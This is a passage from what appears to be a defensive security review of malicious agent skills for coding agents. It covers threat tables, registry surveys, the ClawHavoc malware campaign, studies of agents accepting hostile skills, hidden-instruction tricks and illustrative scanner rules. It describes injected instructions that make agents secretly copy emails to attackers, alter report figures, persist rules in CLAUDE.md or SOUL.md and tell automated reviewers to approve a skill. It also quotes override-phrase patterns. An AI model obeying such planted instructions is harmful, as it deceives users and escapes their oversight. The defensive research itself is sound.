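| The draft report | An instruction in `SKILL.md` to "back up" finished files | An outsider receives the report | Outgoing connections to approved addresses only | Network: the script connects to an unfamiliar address |
| Login tokens in environment variables | The bundled script reads them | An outsider can act as the employee | Starting the agent without those variables | Network: a connection when the script sends them |
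| Every file the employee can change | A harmful new version of the package | Theft or encryption of files | A fixed version, from the company's own copy of the package | Process and file events: a package download, then many file writes |
| Later sessions | The script adds a rule to `CLAUDE.md` | The agent follows the rule even after the employee deletes the skill | Review of every change to that file | File events: Python writes to `CLAUDE.md` |
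| The employee's control over commands | A line that allows all Python commands | Python runs without a prompt | Rejecting broad `allowed-tools` lines at review | Transcript: Python commands that the request doesn't explain |
| The figures in the report | Instructions hidden in the supplier's pages | The model changes a number | Comparing the draft with the result | Transcript: the hidden text, then an edit that nobody requested |
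| The choice of skill | A lookalike called `reports-formatter` | Any of the above | A company list of approved skills and publishers | File events: a new folder where the agent keeps its skills |

Some of these attacks leave very little in the logs. A program receives its environment variables when it starts, so a script can read a token from them without a system call, and the first visible event is the connection that sends the token out. The altered figure may cause no suspicious system event, because the employee asked for the document to be changed. The `CLAUDE.md` row works if a script makes the change. If the model makes it with the agent's own editing tool, the write comes from the same process as every legitimate edit, so a defender has to examine the content.

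SafeDep recommends pinning package versions, reviewing dependencies by hand, scanning skills before use, running their scripts in a sandbox and isolating the agent from the network. One of the scanners it suggests is its own. Network limits help with three rows in the table, even if no one has recognised the skill as malicious. They are awkward to apply here because the skill has to download a package, so the company must either allow access to the public package index or keep its own copy.

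### What the 26.1% survey counted

Liu and colleagues were the first to measure how often such openings occur in public skills. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132.

Their tool, SkillScan, first applied text patterns and a set of ready-made language-model filters. Either could flag a skill, and together they flagged 12,847. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked each flagged skill in full to determine whether the suspicious part was a real weakness. This left 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of all those scanned, with at least one of 14 patterns. Patterns that could send data out appeared in 13.3% of skills and excessive privileges in 11.8%. Only 0.7% contained prompt injection, though the researchers note that hostile instructions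 in ordinary language are the hardest to detect.

To check SkillScan, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. Its precision was 86.7% and its recall 82.5%. Allowing for these errors and for variation in the model's verdicts, Liu and colleagues estimated the true share at between 23% and 30%.

Those figures measure how well SkillScan finds weaknesses, which can be honest mistakes. Nearly half of the flagged skills (12.8% of all skills) had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency without a version number. Another 8.1% had patterns that could come from carelessness or malice, such as sending data to a fixed web address, which an ordinary backup tool also does. The remaining 5.2% had high-severity patterns, which the paper says strongly suggest malicious intent.

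The paper's own manual review found clear signs of malice in 23 of the 87 highest-risk skills, so the share among all 1,619 high-severity skills is probably lower. Security tools also inflate the count, because a program for testing a network's defences has to look for passwords. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a smaller sample, but about two thirds of the 60 flagged skills that the researchers reviewed behaved like legitimate tools.

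The survey may also have missed malicious skills. About 17% of the original collection had disappeared before the analysis, and registries or authors may have deleted some of these skills because they were harmful. The 23 confirmed cases are therefore a minimum for one early snapshot. Researchers later documented larger numbers of malicious skills in public registries in early 2026.

A pattern rated low severity can still be used in an attack. The survey puts dependencies without a version number at the bottom of its scale, but SafeDep's hypothetical attacker relies on one. A scan of the folder cannot show whether the skill's author forgot the number or left it out on purpose. Requiring a fixed version is the remedy in both cases, so the company that installs the skill doesn't have to decide what the author intended.

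### How registries and agents choose a skill

The early threat models started with a skill that was already installed, while later work examined how a skill gets installed. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) assume an attacker who can publish a skill but does not control the registry, other people's skills or the model. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, the registry of the open-source agent OpenClaw, and changed only the text of `SKILL.md`.

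Many registries rank skills by how close their text is in meaning to the search query, using a measure similar to NOVA's. A short addition to a skill's file can raise its score without making the skill more relevant. With additions of about 1% of the file's length, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases and reached the top ten in 80%.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each altered skill competed with only 20 others, and a typical skill would reach the top ten about half the time. The top-three result is stronger evidence, at 56% compared with roughly 15% by chance.

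Saha and colleagues also tested a formula modelled on ClawHub's, which counts popularity:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Altered skills with an average number of downloads, 579, beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Those with no downloads beat it in 94% of cases at launch but only 40% an hour later. Popularity therefore gives some protection, though less against an attacker who can inflate download counts.

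A second experiment tested the step after the search, when the agent chooses a skill. The agent saw two skills that did the same thing, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. Across four models, with 2,000 trials for each, agents chose the one with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time. Agents with no preference would have chosen it 50% of the time. The experiment covered only a choice between two near-identical skills, and an agent choosing among many different skills might behave differently.

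A biased choice matters because agents do little to check why they selected a skill once it starts to run, as *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out. The paper also identifies a commercial motive, since a skill that is selected more often gains users and perhaps income. The threat model therefore has to include publishers who want to divert traffic from competitors but not to steal anything.

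### How often agents accepted malicious skills

An agent's model might still refuse to follow a hostile skill after reading it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 471 shell commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques that defenders use for practice. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 malicious skill files. The researchers placed each file in a repository and asked Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, to build a simple web app there.

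Gemini CLI accepted the harmful command in 95.5 to 96.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 71.6 to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three language models that read the transcripts, and the higher one adds clear cases that the vote missed. An agent recognised a threat and refused in only 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs. Most of the other failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without acting on it.

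"Accepted" mostly means that the agent said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed execution in only one run. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox, which often stopped the agent after it had stated its intention. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment still measures willingness and provides little evidence of how much damage would follow.

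The set-up also favoured the attacker. Both agents ran with automatic approval and were asked to read the whole directory, review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps. An installed skill that the agent must choose based on its description might succeed less often. Qwen Code's result is less certain because the three judging models agreed no more than chance would predict. One judge's votes alone would have given a rate of 22%, and another's 95%. A person who checked a sample of the disputed transcripts without seeing the votes estimated the rate at 70.9%, close to the majority result.

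Even with these limits, the refusal rate is too low for a company to rely on the model as a control. The company has to rely instead on the approval prompt, which this test switched off, and on operating system restrictions.

### Harm divided among several skills

Liu and colleagues left chains of skills outside their main study. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study these chains in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*. All the skills in a session write to the same prompt, so the output of one becomes input for the next, and an attacker can divide a harmful change among several skills. In one of their examples, three skills review a patient's prescriptions. Each contains a small change with a plausible clinical reason, and together they remove a warning about a severe drug interaction before the doctor sees it.

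Zhu and colleagues set three conditions for this kind of attack. Each altered skill must pass a security scan on its own, together they must cause harm in response to a realistic request, and restoring any one of them must remove the harm. They built 213 cases from real ClawHub skills, with an average of 3.25 skills per case, and ran them on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight models. The mean success rate over the 24 combinations was 89.4%. In cases with three skills, restoring one of them cut the success rate to 13–18%.

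The researchers discarded attacks that failed during construction, so all 213 cases had already worked. The 89.4% therefore measures how well successful attacks carry over to other agents and models, and a real attacker's first attempt would probably do worse. The victim must also install several of the attacker's skills together. A plugin can install them all with a single approval, but nobody knows how often this happens. Zhu and colleagues describe their results as a stress test.

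Five scanners that examine one skill at a time passed 87 to 94% of the altered skills and 91 to 97% of the originals, so an alert was almost no help in telling whether a skill had been altered. This was partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had rejected any skill that failed one of those scanners. But scanners that read the whole set together did little better. The team's prototype has a model describe what each skill commits the agent to do and then consider what the combination could lead to. It reduced the share of undetected attacks by more than 30 percentage points where one skill's output fed the next, and by less where the harm came from separate fragments.

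An attacker may not need to write the skills. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) considers an adversary with only an ordinary user's access, who looks for individually harmless public skills that perform a malicious task when somebody enables them together. The attack uses only permissions the agent already has. One skill might read private files and another publish web pages, and a reviewer could reasonably approve either. The reviewer has to know which other skills are installed on the same machine to catch the combination.

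## January to March 2026: malicious skills appear in public registries

New skills appeared at a slow, steady rate until mid-January 2026. By early February, people were publishing several hundred a day, according to *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al.), a study from the security company Snyk. Some of the new publishers were criminals, and their largest known campaign was on ClawHub, where OpenClaw users look for skills. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and can execute shell commands, and owners often connect it to their email, calendar and messages.

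### The ClawHub campaign

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and validated its findings himself. Koi (2026) reports 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to what looks like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The campaign offered skills that many people would search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

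The documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section required users to install another program first. Windows users had to download a ZIP archive, open it with a password from the instructions, and run the program inside, a trojan that could record keystrokes. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into Terminal. The command downloaded a script, which then downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys (which let a user log in to other machines) and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets.

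The Mac version left a distinctive series of events. A shell decoded a block of text and ran the result, `curl` downloaded a program into the temporary folder, another command cleared the attributes macOS uses to mark downloaded files, and the program started. A detection rule can look for that series, but it will miss the attack if it also requires a coding agent among the parent processes. The user pasted the command into Terminal, so the agent was not a parent process.

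Three of the six skills outside the campaign used the same trick with a different fake program. Two hid a backdoor in working code, and one sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824, with new finds that included fake security scanners. The malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the registry grew faster than the campaign. ClawHub also began scanning every upload with VirusTotal that month, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

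### Why antivirus engines found nothing

On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) described a ClawHub publisher called hightower6eu, who had uploaded at least 314 skills, all of them malicious. VirusTotal checks each file it receives with dozens of antivirus engines, but none flagged the publisher's "Yahoo Finance" skill.

The engines had little to find because the skill contained almost no code and consisted mainly of instructions and links to files elsewhere. Several engines recognised the Windows program behind one link, and 16 recognised the Mac program behind the other, but the user downloaded these programs separately, after the skill had passed the scan. The Windows program was also in a password-protected archive, which an automated scanner usually cannot open but a person reading the instructions can.

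Both programs have the same file hashes (digital fingerprints) as files in Koi's audit. The 314 skills probably overlap heavily with Koi's 335, so adding the two numbers would count many skills twice.

VirusTotal found the skills with Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to analyze `SKILL.md` and the files it refers to and describe what the skill would do. In this case, the description included a requirement that the user download and run outside code before using the skill. Many legitimate skills also require another program, so flagging that requirement alone would produce many false alerts. It is much stronger evidence when the code comes from an unknown source in a password-protected archive.

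VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by then and reported malicious characteristics in "hundreds" of them. It warned that many skills its model flagged as dangerous were merely badly written, with passwords left in the code or more permissions than they needed.

### Five more techniques and their traces

Three days later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) examined five skills that each did something different. Each left a different trace.

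| Skill | What it did | What a defender can look for |
|---|---|---|
| better-polymarket, a tool for prediction-market odds | Opened a reverse shell from within working code | Python starting `curl` and a shell, then a Bash process that stays connected to one address after the agent has finished |
| wake-up, a "collective consciousness" for agents | Told the agent to recruit other agents and to contact a server for new instructions | A file called `HEARTBEAT.md` and a connection to the same site every four hours |
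| evilweather, a weather tool | Added the attacker's SSH key to the machine while it displayed the weather | A new line in `/root/.ssh/authorized_keys` |
| rankaj, another weather tool | Sent the user's keys to an outside site along with weather data | A script that opens the agent's `.env` file and then connects to webhook.site |
| devinism, "the first AI religion" | Added text to the agent's permanent instructions | New lines in `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md` |

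The better-polymarket script had more than 460 lines, most of them working code, and a reviewer who skimmed it would have seen an ordinary tool. The backdoor opened before the script read the user's command, so an agent that only requested the help text would have triggered it. Testing an unfamiliar script this way is therefore safer on an isolated machine.

The theft by rankaj is easier to log than a theft from environment variables, because the script has to open the `.env` file and a Falco rule can alert when an unexpected program opens it. The outgoing connection is a weaker signal, because the tool also fetches weather data and developers use webhook.site for ordinary tests.

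With evilweather, the attacker can log in later only if the machine runs an SSH service that outsiders can reach, which many containers don't. The command suppresses its error messages, so the user sees only the weather even if the attempt fails.

The devinism case matters most for the threat model. OpenClaw loads two files whenever it runs: `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's character, and `AGENTS.md`, which contains rules for its conduct. The devinism skill's installer adds "reminders" to both. If the user deletes the skill's folder, those lines may remain and keep influencing the agent, with no suspicious process or connection to find. The skill's author calls it a benign demonstration, but an attacker could use the same method to tell the agent to stop asking before it runs commands.

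VirusTotal recommends protecting these files as carefully as SSH keys by making them read-only by default and reviewing every change. A log of file writes would also have recorded the change devinism made, because it used an installer script.

### Confirming malice by running the skills

VirusTotal's Code Insight judges a skill by reading its files. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, asked for stronger proof and counted a skill only if it misbehaved when they ran it. Their study had four stages:

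1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, the registries that the 26.1% survey had used a month earlier.
2. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs another script. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model also read each `SKILL.md` for hostile instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
3. They ran every candidate in an isolated container. In 762 cases they saw at least one sign of harm.
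4. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762, comparing each skill's documentation with its code and behaviour. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

In the third stage, the researchers detonated the skills, meaning they ran them in isolated containers to observe their behavior. Each container held decoy credentials, which were fake API keys and SSH keys that no legitimate skill had a reason to send anywhere. Separate tools recorded network traffic, system calls, and file changes. If a skill read a decoy key and the key then appeared in its outgoing traffic, the researchers had evidence of theft. Such evidence is hard to get from code alone, because a legitimate skill may read the same variable to log in to a service. The other signs were undocumented connections, hidden code that became visible when it ran, and unexpected attempts to gain administrator rights.

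The researchers ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, some written by GPT-5.2. Most of the 605 skills not confirmed as malicious in the final review were harmless tools, such as password managers and programs for testing network defences. Without that review, about four in five of the skills that behaved suspiciously when run would have been false alerts.

The main weakness is the 60-second time limit. The researchers checked for missed attacks by examining 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to become visible. The same rate across all 4,130 would mean about 80 missed attacks, which would raise the total by about half. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the limit. If even a tenth of those were harmful, the true total would be more than three times as high. Liu, Chen and colleagues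 acknowledge that the 157 confirmed cases are therefore a minimum.

They also claim a precision of 99.6%, from a separate test on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. But they report an average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five rounds, or three in all, which would put precision at 98% at most. The manual review is better evidence that the 157 skills were malicious. The registries later removed all of them, which supports the result, though a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported.

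The paper is less reliable on past attacks. It claims that the espionage group GTG-1002 used a skill to install a backdoor, but Anthropic detected that campaign in mid-September 2025, a month before it released skills. The paper also treats Cherny's ransomware skill as evidence of what adversaries were doing, although Cherny built it as a test.

One of the 157 skills may also be a researcher's test. It is a near-exact copy of a PowerPoint skill, with three added lines that tell the agent to run a backup script, which uploads the user's file. Schmotz and colleagues had described the same change to this kind of skill in October. The two registries list skills from public GitHub repositories, so they could easily have picked up a copy of the demonstration.

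### Two types of attacker, and one very productive publisher

Liu, Chen and colleagues divide most of the 157 skills into two types. The 110 "data thieves" download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. The 16 "agent hijackers" give the model instructions that override the user's. Another eight skills do both, and 23 do neither. If the two methods were unrelated, about 18 skills would have combined them, so the researchers conclude that attackers tend to choose one or the other.

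That conclusion is weaker because a single actor produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) by filling in a template with different brand names. Every copy contained the same 26 lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. The researchers' figures imply that at least 75 of the 110 data-stealing skills came from this actor. Their statistical test treats each skill as a separate decision by an attacker, but one person may have decided once and copied the result.

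The template makes this publisher easy to catch. Of its 85 skills, 83 both collected credentials and ran a downloaded script, compared with 5 of the other 72 malicious skills. A registry could check uploaded skills for that combination or for the 26 repeated lines. The repeated lines are probably the safer test, because legitimate installers can also read a key and fetch a script.

Skills that hijack the agent are harder to detect. One email skill contained instructions to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient of messages and not to mention it to the user. The instructions in a Slack skill banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. The email skill needs no suspicious program, because the agent sends an ordinary message through an ordinary account. A defender would have to find the instruction in `SKILL.md` or the extra address in the session transcript.

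A few skills used the agent's own features. One registered hooks that watched every tool call and sent the results to an outside server. Another redirected all requests for Claude to a server the attacker controlled, which would receive every prompt and document. Both skills changed the agent's configuration, so a defender can find the changes by comparing it with an approved copy.

The researchers labelled 632 weaknesses in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% were in scripts, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them. The researchers suggest comparing what a skill's documentation promises with what the skill does, since 73.2% of the malicious skills had some undocumented behaviour. That percentage is a rough estimate of this check's recall. The check's precision is unknown, because the study measured undocumented behaviour only in malicious skills,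 and honest developers also forget to document things.

### Later counts, and instructions that reviewers cannot see

In October 2026 VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, a much larger analysis covering 35,878 skills that people and registries had submitted to it. It counts 6,637 malicious skills, or 18.5%. Of those, 62% contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain language, so the pattern of the hightower6eu skills had become the usual one.

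Most of the authors made no attempt to hide their instructions. A person who read the files could see them, although the wording often made them look routine. In 90 skills (1.4% of the malicious ones) the author had exploited the difference between what a reviewer sees on screen and what the agent reads:

- In 56 skills the instruction followed a long run of blank lines, below the point where the document seemed to end. One skill for World Health Organization data used this to make the agent report zero malaria in Nigeria, whatever the real figure.
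- In 28 it was in an HTML comment.
- In six the author used invisible Unicode characters, either to write the instruction or to break up words that a scanner might search for.

VirusTotal counted a skill only when the hidden part was itself the malicious instruction, so these figures are minimums. Some of the six skills with invisible characters were demonstrations with harmless payloads. One of them also contained a message claiming that an audit had found the skill safe and telling automated reviewers to approve it. A scanner that uses a language model has to treat such a message as evidence, not as an instruction.

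A reviewer should read the raw file to the end. A scanner should remove invisible characters and collapse blank lines before it applies any rule, because a rule that looks for a phrase such as "API keys" will miss the phrase if there are invisible characters between the words.

ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026, flagged around 25,000 as suspicious and called more than 3,000 directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. In November, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis, but not how many skills Acronis had examined.

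### Why the prevalence figures differ

Estimates of how many public skills are malicious or unsafe range from 0.16% to more than a third.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857, all of ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | Skills with an issue at a level other than Critical | 1,467 | 36.8% |
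| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Skills with a Critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malicious payloads confirmed by hand | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills that misbehaved in a container and failed a manual review | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | "Directly malicious" skills | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |
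| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted files | Malicious skills | 6,637 | 18.5% |

The highest figure is a poor measure of malice, because Snyk's scanners rate a skill as a medium risk if it reads web pages or has access to a trading account, as legitimate news readers and trading tools do. A skill can also have issues at several levels, so the 36.8% and the 13.4% may include some of the same skills.

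Koi and Snyk examined the same registry, ClawHub, at about the same time, but Koi reported 341 malicious skills and Snyk confirmed 76. A likely reason is that Snyk confirmed only part of what its scanners had found. The scanners flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to the 11.9% that Koi reported as malicious, and such downloads were the main method of the ClawHavoc campaign. Duplicates don't explain the gap, because Snyk merged only versions of the same skill by the same author, and the ClawHavoc skills had different names.

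Snyk also found that all 76 of its confirmed cases triggered both its malicious-code and suspicious-download scanners. This is weak evidence about the scanners' recall, because Snyk had used them to choose which skills to check.

The 0.16% figure comes from different registries, an earlier date and a stricter test. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills in January, when bulk uploads to ClawHub were only starting, and counted only harm that appeared within a minute. VirusTotal's 18.5% may instead be too high, because people are more likely to submit a file if they already suspect it.

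A single publisher can also change these figures a lot. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Without the publisher of the 85 brand imitations, the 0.16% would fall to 0.07%. These lower rates are much closer together, which suggests that most of the difference between the two studies came from two people or groups who automated their uploads.

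None of the figures measures how many users a malicious skill reached. In August 2026 one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. But one user can download a skill many times, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

A scanner's precision also depends on the share of skills that are malicious. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. About 71% of its alerts would be correct if 11.9% of skills were malicious, which is Koi's figure, but fewer than 3% would be correct if the share were 0.16%. A vendor that tests its scanner on ClawHub during a campaign will therefore report far better precision than a company would get on a registry with a smaller share of malicious skills.

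## February to May 2026: rules that scan a skill before it is installed

Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* points out that companies rarely scan a folder of skills as they do software, because it doesn't look like a software project. In 2026, however, defenders could choose among several free scanners built for skills. These scanners read a skill's files without running them, and most combine four layers: text pattern matching, code analysis, a language model that reads the skill, and a final step that merges the findings.

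A harmless version of the imaginary `report-formatter` skill shows what each layer has to cope with. `UV_INSTALLER_URL` stands for the official address of the `uv` tool:

```
---
name: report-formatter
description: Turns a draft into a Word document in the company's style
---

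## Prerequisites
Install uv, which runs the bundled script:
curl -LsSf UV_INSTALLER_URL | sh

<!-- Template last checked in March 2026 -->
Always run scripts/format.py on a copy of the draft.
```

### The layers of a scanner

Cisco's *Skill Scanner* has the most clearly separated layers. It first applies text patterns, some of them YARA rules, to every file. Patterns are fast and give the same result each time, but they ignore context. The harmless skill contains three things that attackers also use: a download piped straight to a shell, a comment hidden on the formatted page, and an instruction to "always run" something.

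The next layer examines code. Cisco checks the integrity of compiled Python files, because Python can run a compiled file that differs from the readable script beside it. It also uses taint analysis, which tracks where data from a sensitive source ends up. Suppose a script reads a password into one variable, copies it into a second and sends the second to a website. Each line looks ordinary on its own, so a text pattern would miss the leak, but taint analysis can detect it by tracking the password through both variables. Cisco runs taint analysis on shell commands by default, but on Python only if the user switches it on.

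The language model is also optional in Cisco's scanner, which can repeat the model's review several times and keep only the findings that most runs agree on. A scanner typically gives the model the text of `SKILL.md` and a list of questions. In their study of 157 malicious skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues told the model to act as a security analyst and asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the skill tries to override the user's instructions, whether it hides instructions, and whether it pressures the agent into unsafe actions. The model also had to quote its evidence.

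In the last step, the scanner uses the model a second time to review the findings from all layers and remove likely false alerts. Cisco calls this the meta-analyzer. The user chooses which severity level should stop an installation. Cisco warns that a scan with no findings doesn't mean the skill is safe.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* has a broader list of patterns, 64 at first and 68 in a later version. Several compare one part of a skill with another, such as the permissions it declares with those its code uses. An optional stage uses a model to compare the skill's description with what its code does. SkillSpector also looks up the skill's dependencies in a public database of known vulnerabilities.

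SkillSpector adds 50 points for each critical issue, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts. A score above 50 means "do not install". If SkillSpector's patterns matched the same three parts of the harmless skill, it would score (25 + 25 + 10) × 1.3 = 78, and the advice would be not to install it. A malicious skill with a single hidden instruction and no script would score 25, which means only "caution". NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends that publishers follow a stricter rule and hold back any skill with a high or critical finding until someone fixes the finding or formally accepts it.

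NVIDIA gives a precision of about 87% with the model stage switched on, but describes no test of its own. The figure probably comes from the earlier survey of 31,132 skills, which NVIDIA cites as its research basis and which reported 86.7% for a different tool, SkillScan. If so, it applies to detecting weaknesses rather than malice.

Snyk's scanner, Agent Scan (formerly mcp-scan), combines several specially adapted models with fixed rules. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the scanner finds the agents on a computer through their configuration files, then checks the skills and MCP servers connected to them. A security team can run it periodically on every machine in a company. Snyk has also connected it to the `npx skills` installer, so servers at the web company Vercel request a scan whenever someone installs a skill that way.

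Snyk (2026) groups its checks under eight policies. Three of them produce critical alerts: prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. A sample report on a fake ClawHub tool lists six alerts, most of them about the same download. One of the six reports the password for the attacker's archive as a leaked secret. Merging the alerts about the download would help, since an analyst needs only one.

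VirusTotal's Code Insight relies much more on the model. It produces a written description of what a skill does, which suits skills that consist almost entirely of instructions, like those of hightower6eu on ClawHub. Someone still has to decide whether the described behaviour is acceptable. Cisco's scanner can also query VirusTotal, but only to look up the fingerprints of binary files, and that lookup would not have caught those skills.

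### Fourteen patterns and the honest text they match

Liu, Chen and colleagues used 14 patterns to choose which of 98,380 skills to run in a sandbox. They grouped the patterns by phase of attack, following MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The table shows how many times each pattern occurred in the 157 skills they later confirmed as malicious. A skill can contain the same pattern more than once.

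| Phase, with malicious skills affected | Pattern | What the scanner looks for | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (12) | File system enumeration | A search for SSH keys, cloud settings or certificates | 13 |
| | Network reconnaissance | Network scanning tools and direct connections | 0 |
| Credential access (107) | Credential harvesting | Code that reads environment variables named "key", "token" or similar | 112 |
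| | Credential file access | Code that opens `.env` files or stored logins | 17 |
| Execution (118) | Command injection | User input inside a system command | 5 |
| | Remote script execution | A download that goes straight to a shell | 159 |
| Defence evasion (25) | Obfuscated code | Encoded text that a script decodes and runs | 15 |
| | Hidden instructions | Comments and invisible characters | 16 |
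| Exfiltration (90) | External transmission | A web request to another machine | 86 |
| | Exfiltration through executed code | Dynamically executed code that makes web requests | 35 |
| Impact (109) | Instruction override | "Ignore" or "disregard" near words such as "previous" or "safety" | 39 |
| | Behaviour manipulation | "Always", "never" or "must" near words such as "run" or "execute" | 119 |
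| | Excessive permissions | Permissions that the documented purpose doesn't need | 4 |
| | Privilege escalation | `sudo` and changes to file permissions or ownership | 12 |

The researchers think network reconnaissance never appeared because a skill already runs on a machine where the user is logged in, so an attacker gains little by scanning the network.

One attacker, the publisher of 85 brand imitations, accounts for 370 of the 632 occurrences. A scanner tuned to the most frequent patterns would therefore be tuned largely to that attacker's template.

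Most of the patterns also match ordinary text. "Always run the tests before you commit" fits the behaviour pattern, and a skill that warns its agent about pages containing "ignore previous instructions" fits the override pattern. The published search expressions are simplified. They would surely match far more than the 4.4% of skills that the researchers kept for the next stage, so the full versions must be narrower.

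Combining patterns should help, and the paper singles out credential harvesting and external transmission. The two occur together in 58 of the 157 skills, and a skill's odds of sending data out are 2.2 times higher if it also harvests credentials. The evidence for this link is weak. The researchers say that their result (p = 0.020) survives a correction for testing many pairs at once, but for the 91 pairs they mention the threshold would be about 0.0005. They also looked for the pair only in malicious skills, although legitimate skills that log in to an online service contain both patterns too. A scanner can distinguish these from theft only by where the data goes, so it needs to know which address belongs to the service.

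Severity ratings can also mislead. In the 25 simplest malicious skills, 71% of the weaknesses were rated high or critical, compared with 60% in the ten most elaborate, which added many less severe techniques to the main attack. A team that handled alerts in order of average severity would reach the elaborate attacks last, though ten skills are too few to be sure of this.

### A rule for set-up instructions that fetch outside code

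The ClawHavoc skills asked users to install another program first. A first attempt at a YARA rule for that trick looks for a set-up heading and a word for downloading. This rule and the other code in this section are illustrations:

```
rule setup_fetches_code
{
  strings:
    $setup = /\n#{1,4} *(prerequisites|setup|installation)/ nocase
    $fetch = /\b(curl|wget|download)\b/ nocase
  condition:
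    $setup and $fetch
}
```

`$setup` matches a heading line that begins with one to four `#` signs followed by one of the three words. `nocase` makes the rule ignore capitalization. The rule matches the malicious skills, but also the harmless report formatter, which has a "Prerequisites" heading and a `curl` command. Many useful skills need an outside program. One example is a skill that runs Cisco's tool. Its audit page on ClawHub, *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, describes the skill as coherent and advises caution about the program it installs.

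The difference lies in how the attackers concealed the download. Snyk's examples include an archive with a password and a command encoded in Base64, and its sample report describes a script fetched from a bare numerical address. The refined rule requires one of these:

```
rule setup_fetches_concealed_code
{
  strings:
    $setup    = /\n#{1,4} *(prerequisites|setup|installation)/ nocase
    $fetch    = /\b(curl|wget|download)\b/ nocase
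    $password = /(unzip +-P|extract[^\n]{0,40}pass)/ nocase
    $decode   = /base64 +(-d|--decode)/ nocase
    $bare_ip  = /:\/\/[0-9]{1,3}(\.[0-9]{1,3}){3}/
  condition:
    $setup and ($decode or ($fetch and ($password or $bare_ip)))
}
```

`$decode` is enough without `$fetch` because the encoding can hide the word `curl`. The report formatter no longer matches because it downloads its tool openly from a named site. Snyk's examples of a password-protected archive and an encoded command still match. A ClawHavoc skill whose Mac command was on a text-sharing site would also match, as long as the same file gave Windows users a password for their archive.

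The refined rule gives up some recall for this precision. It misses an unprotected program from an unknown author, which Snyk's scanner flags as suspicious. It also misses set-up instructions in languages other than English, and NVIDIA lists non-English text as a limit of its own scanner too. The rule still produces some false alerts, for example on a skill that teaches reviewers about malware and quotes such a command. A language model can usually recognise a quotation, so it is better to use a match to prompt a closer check than to block the skill.

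### A check for text that reviewers cannot see

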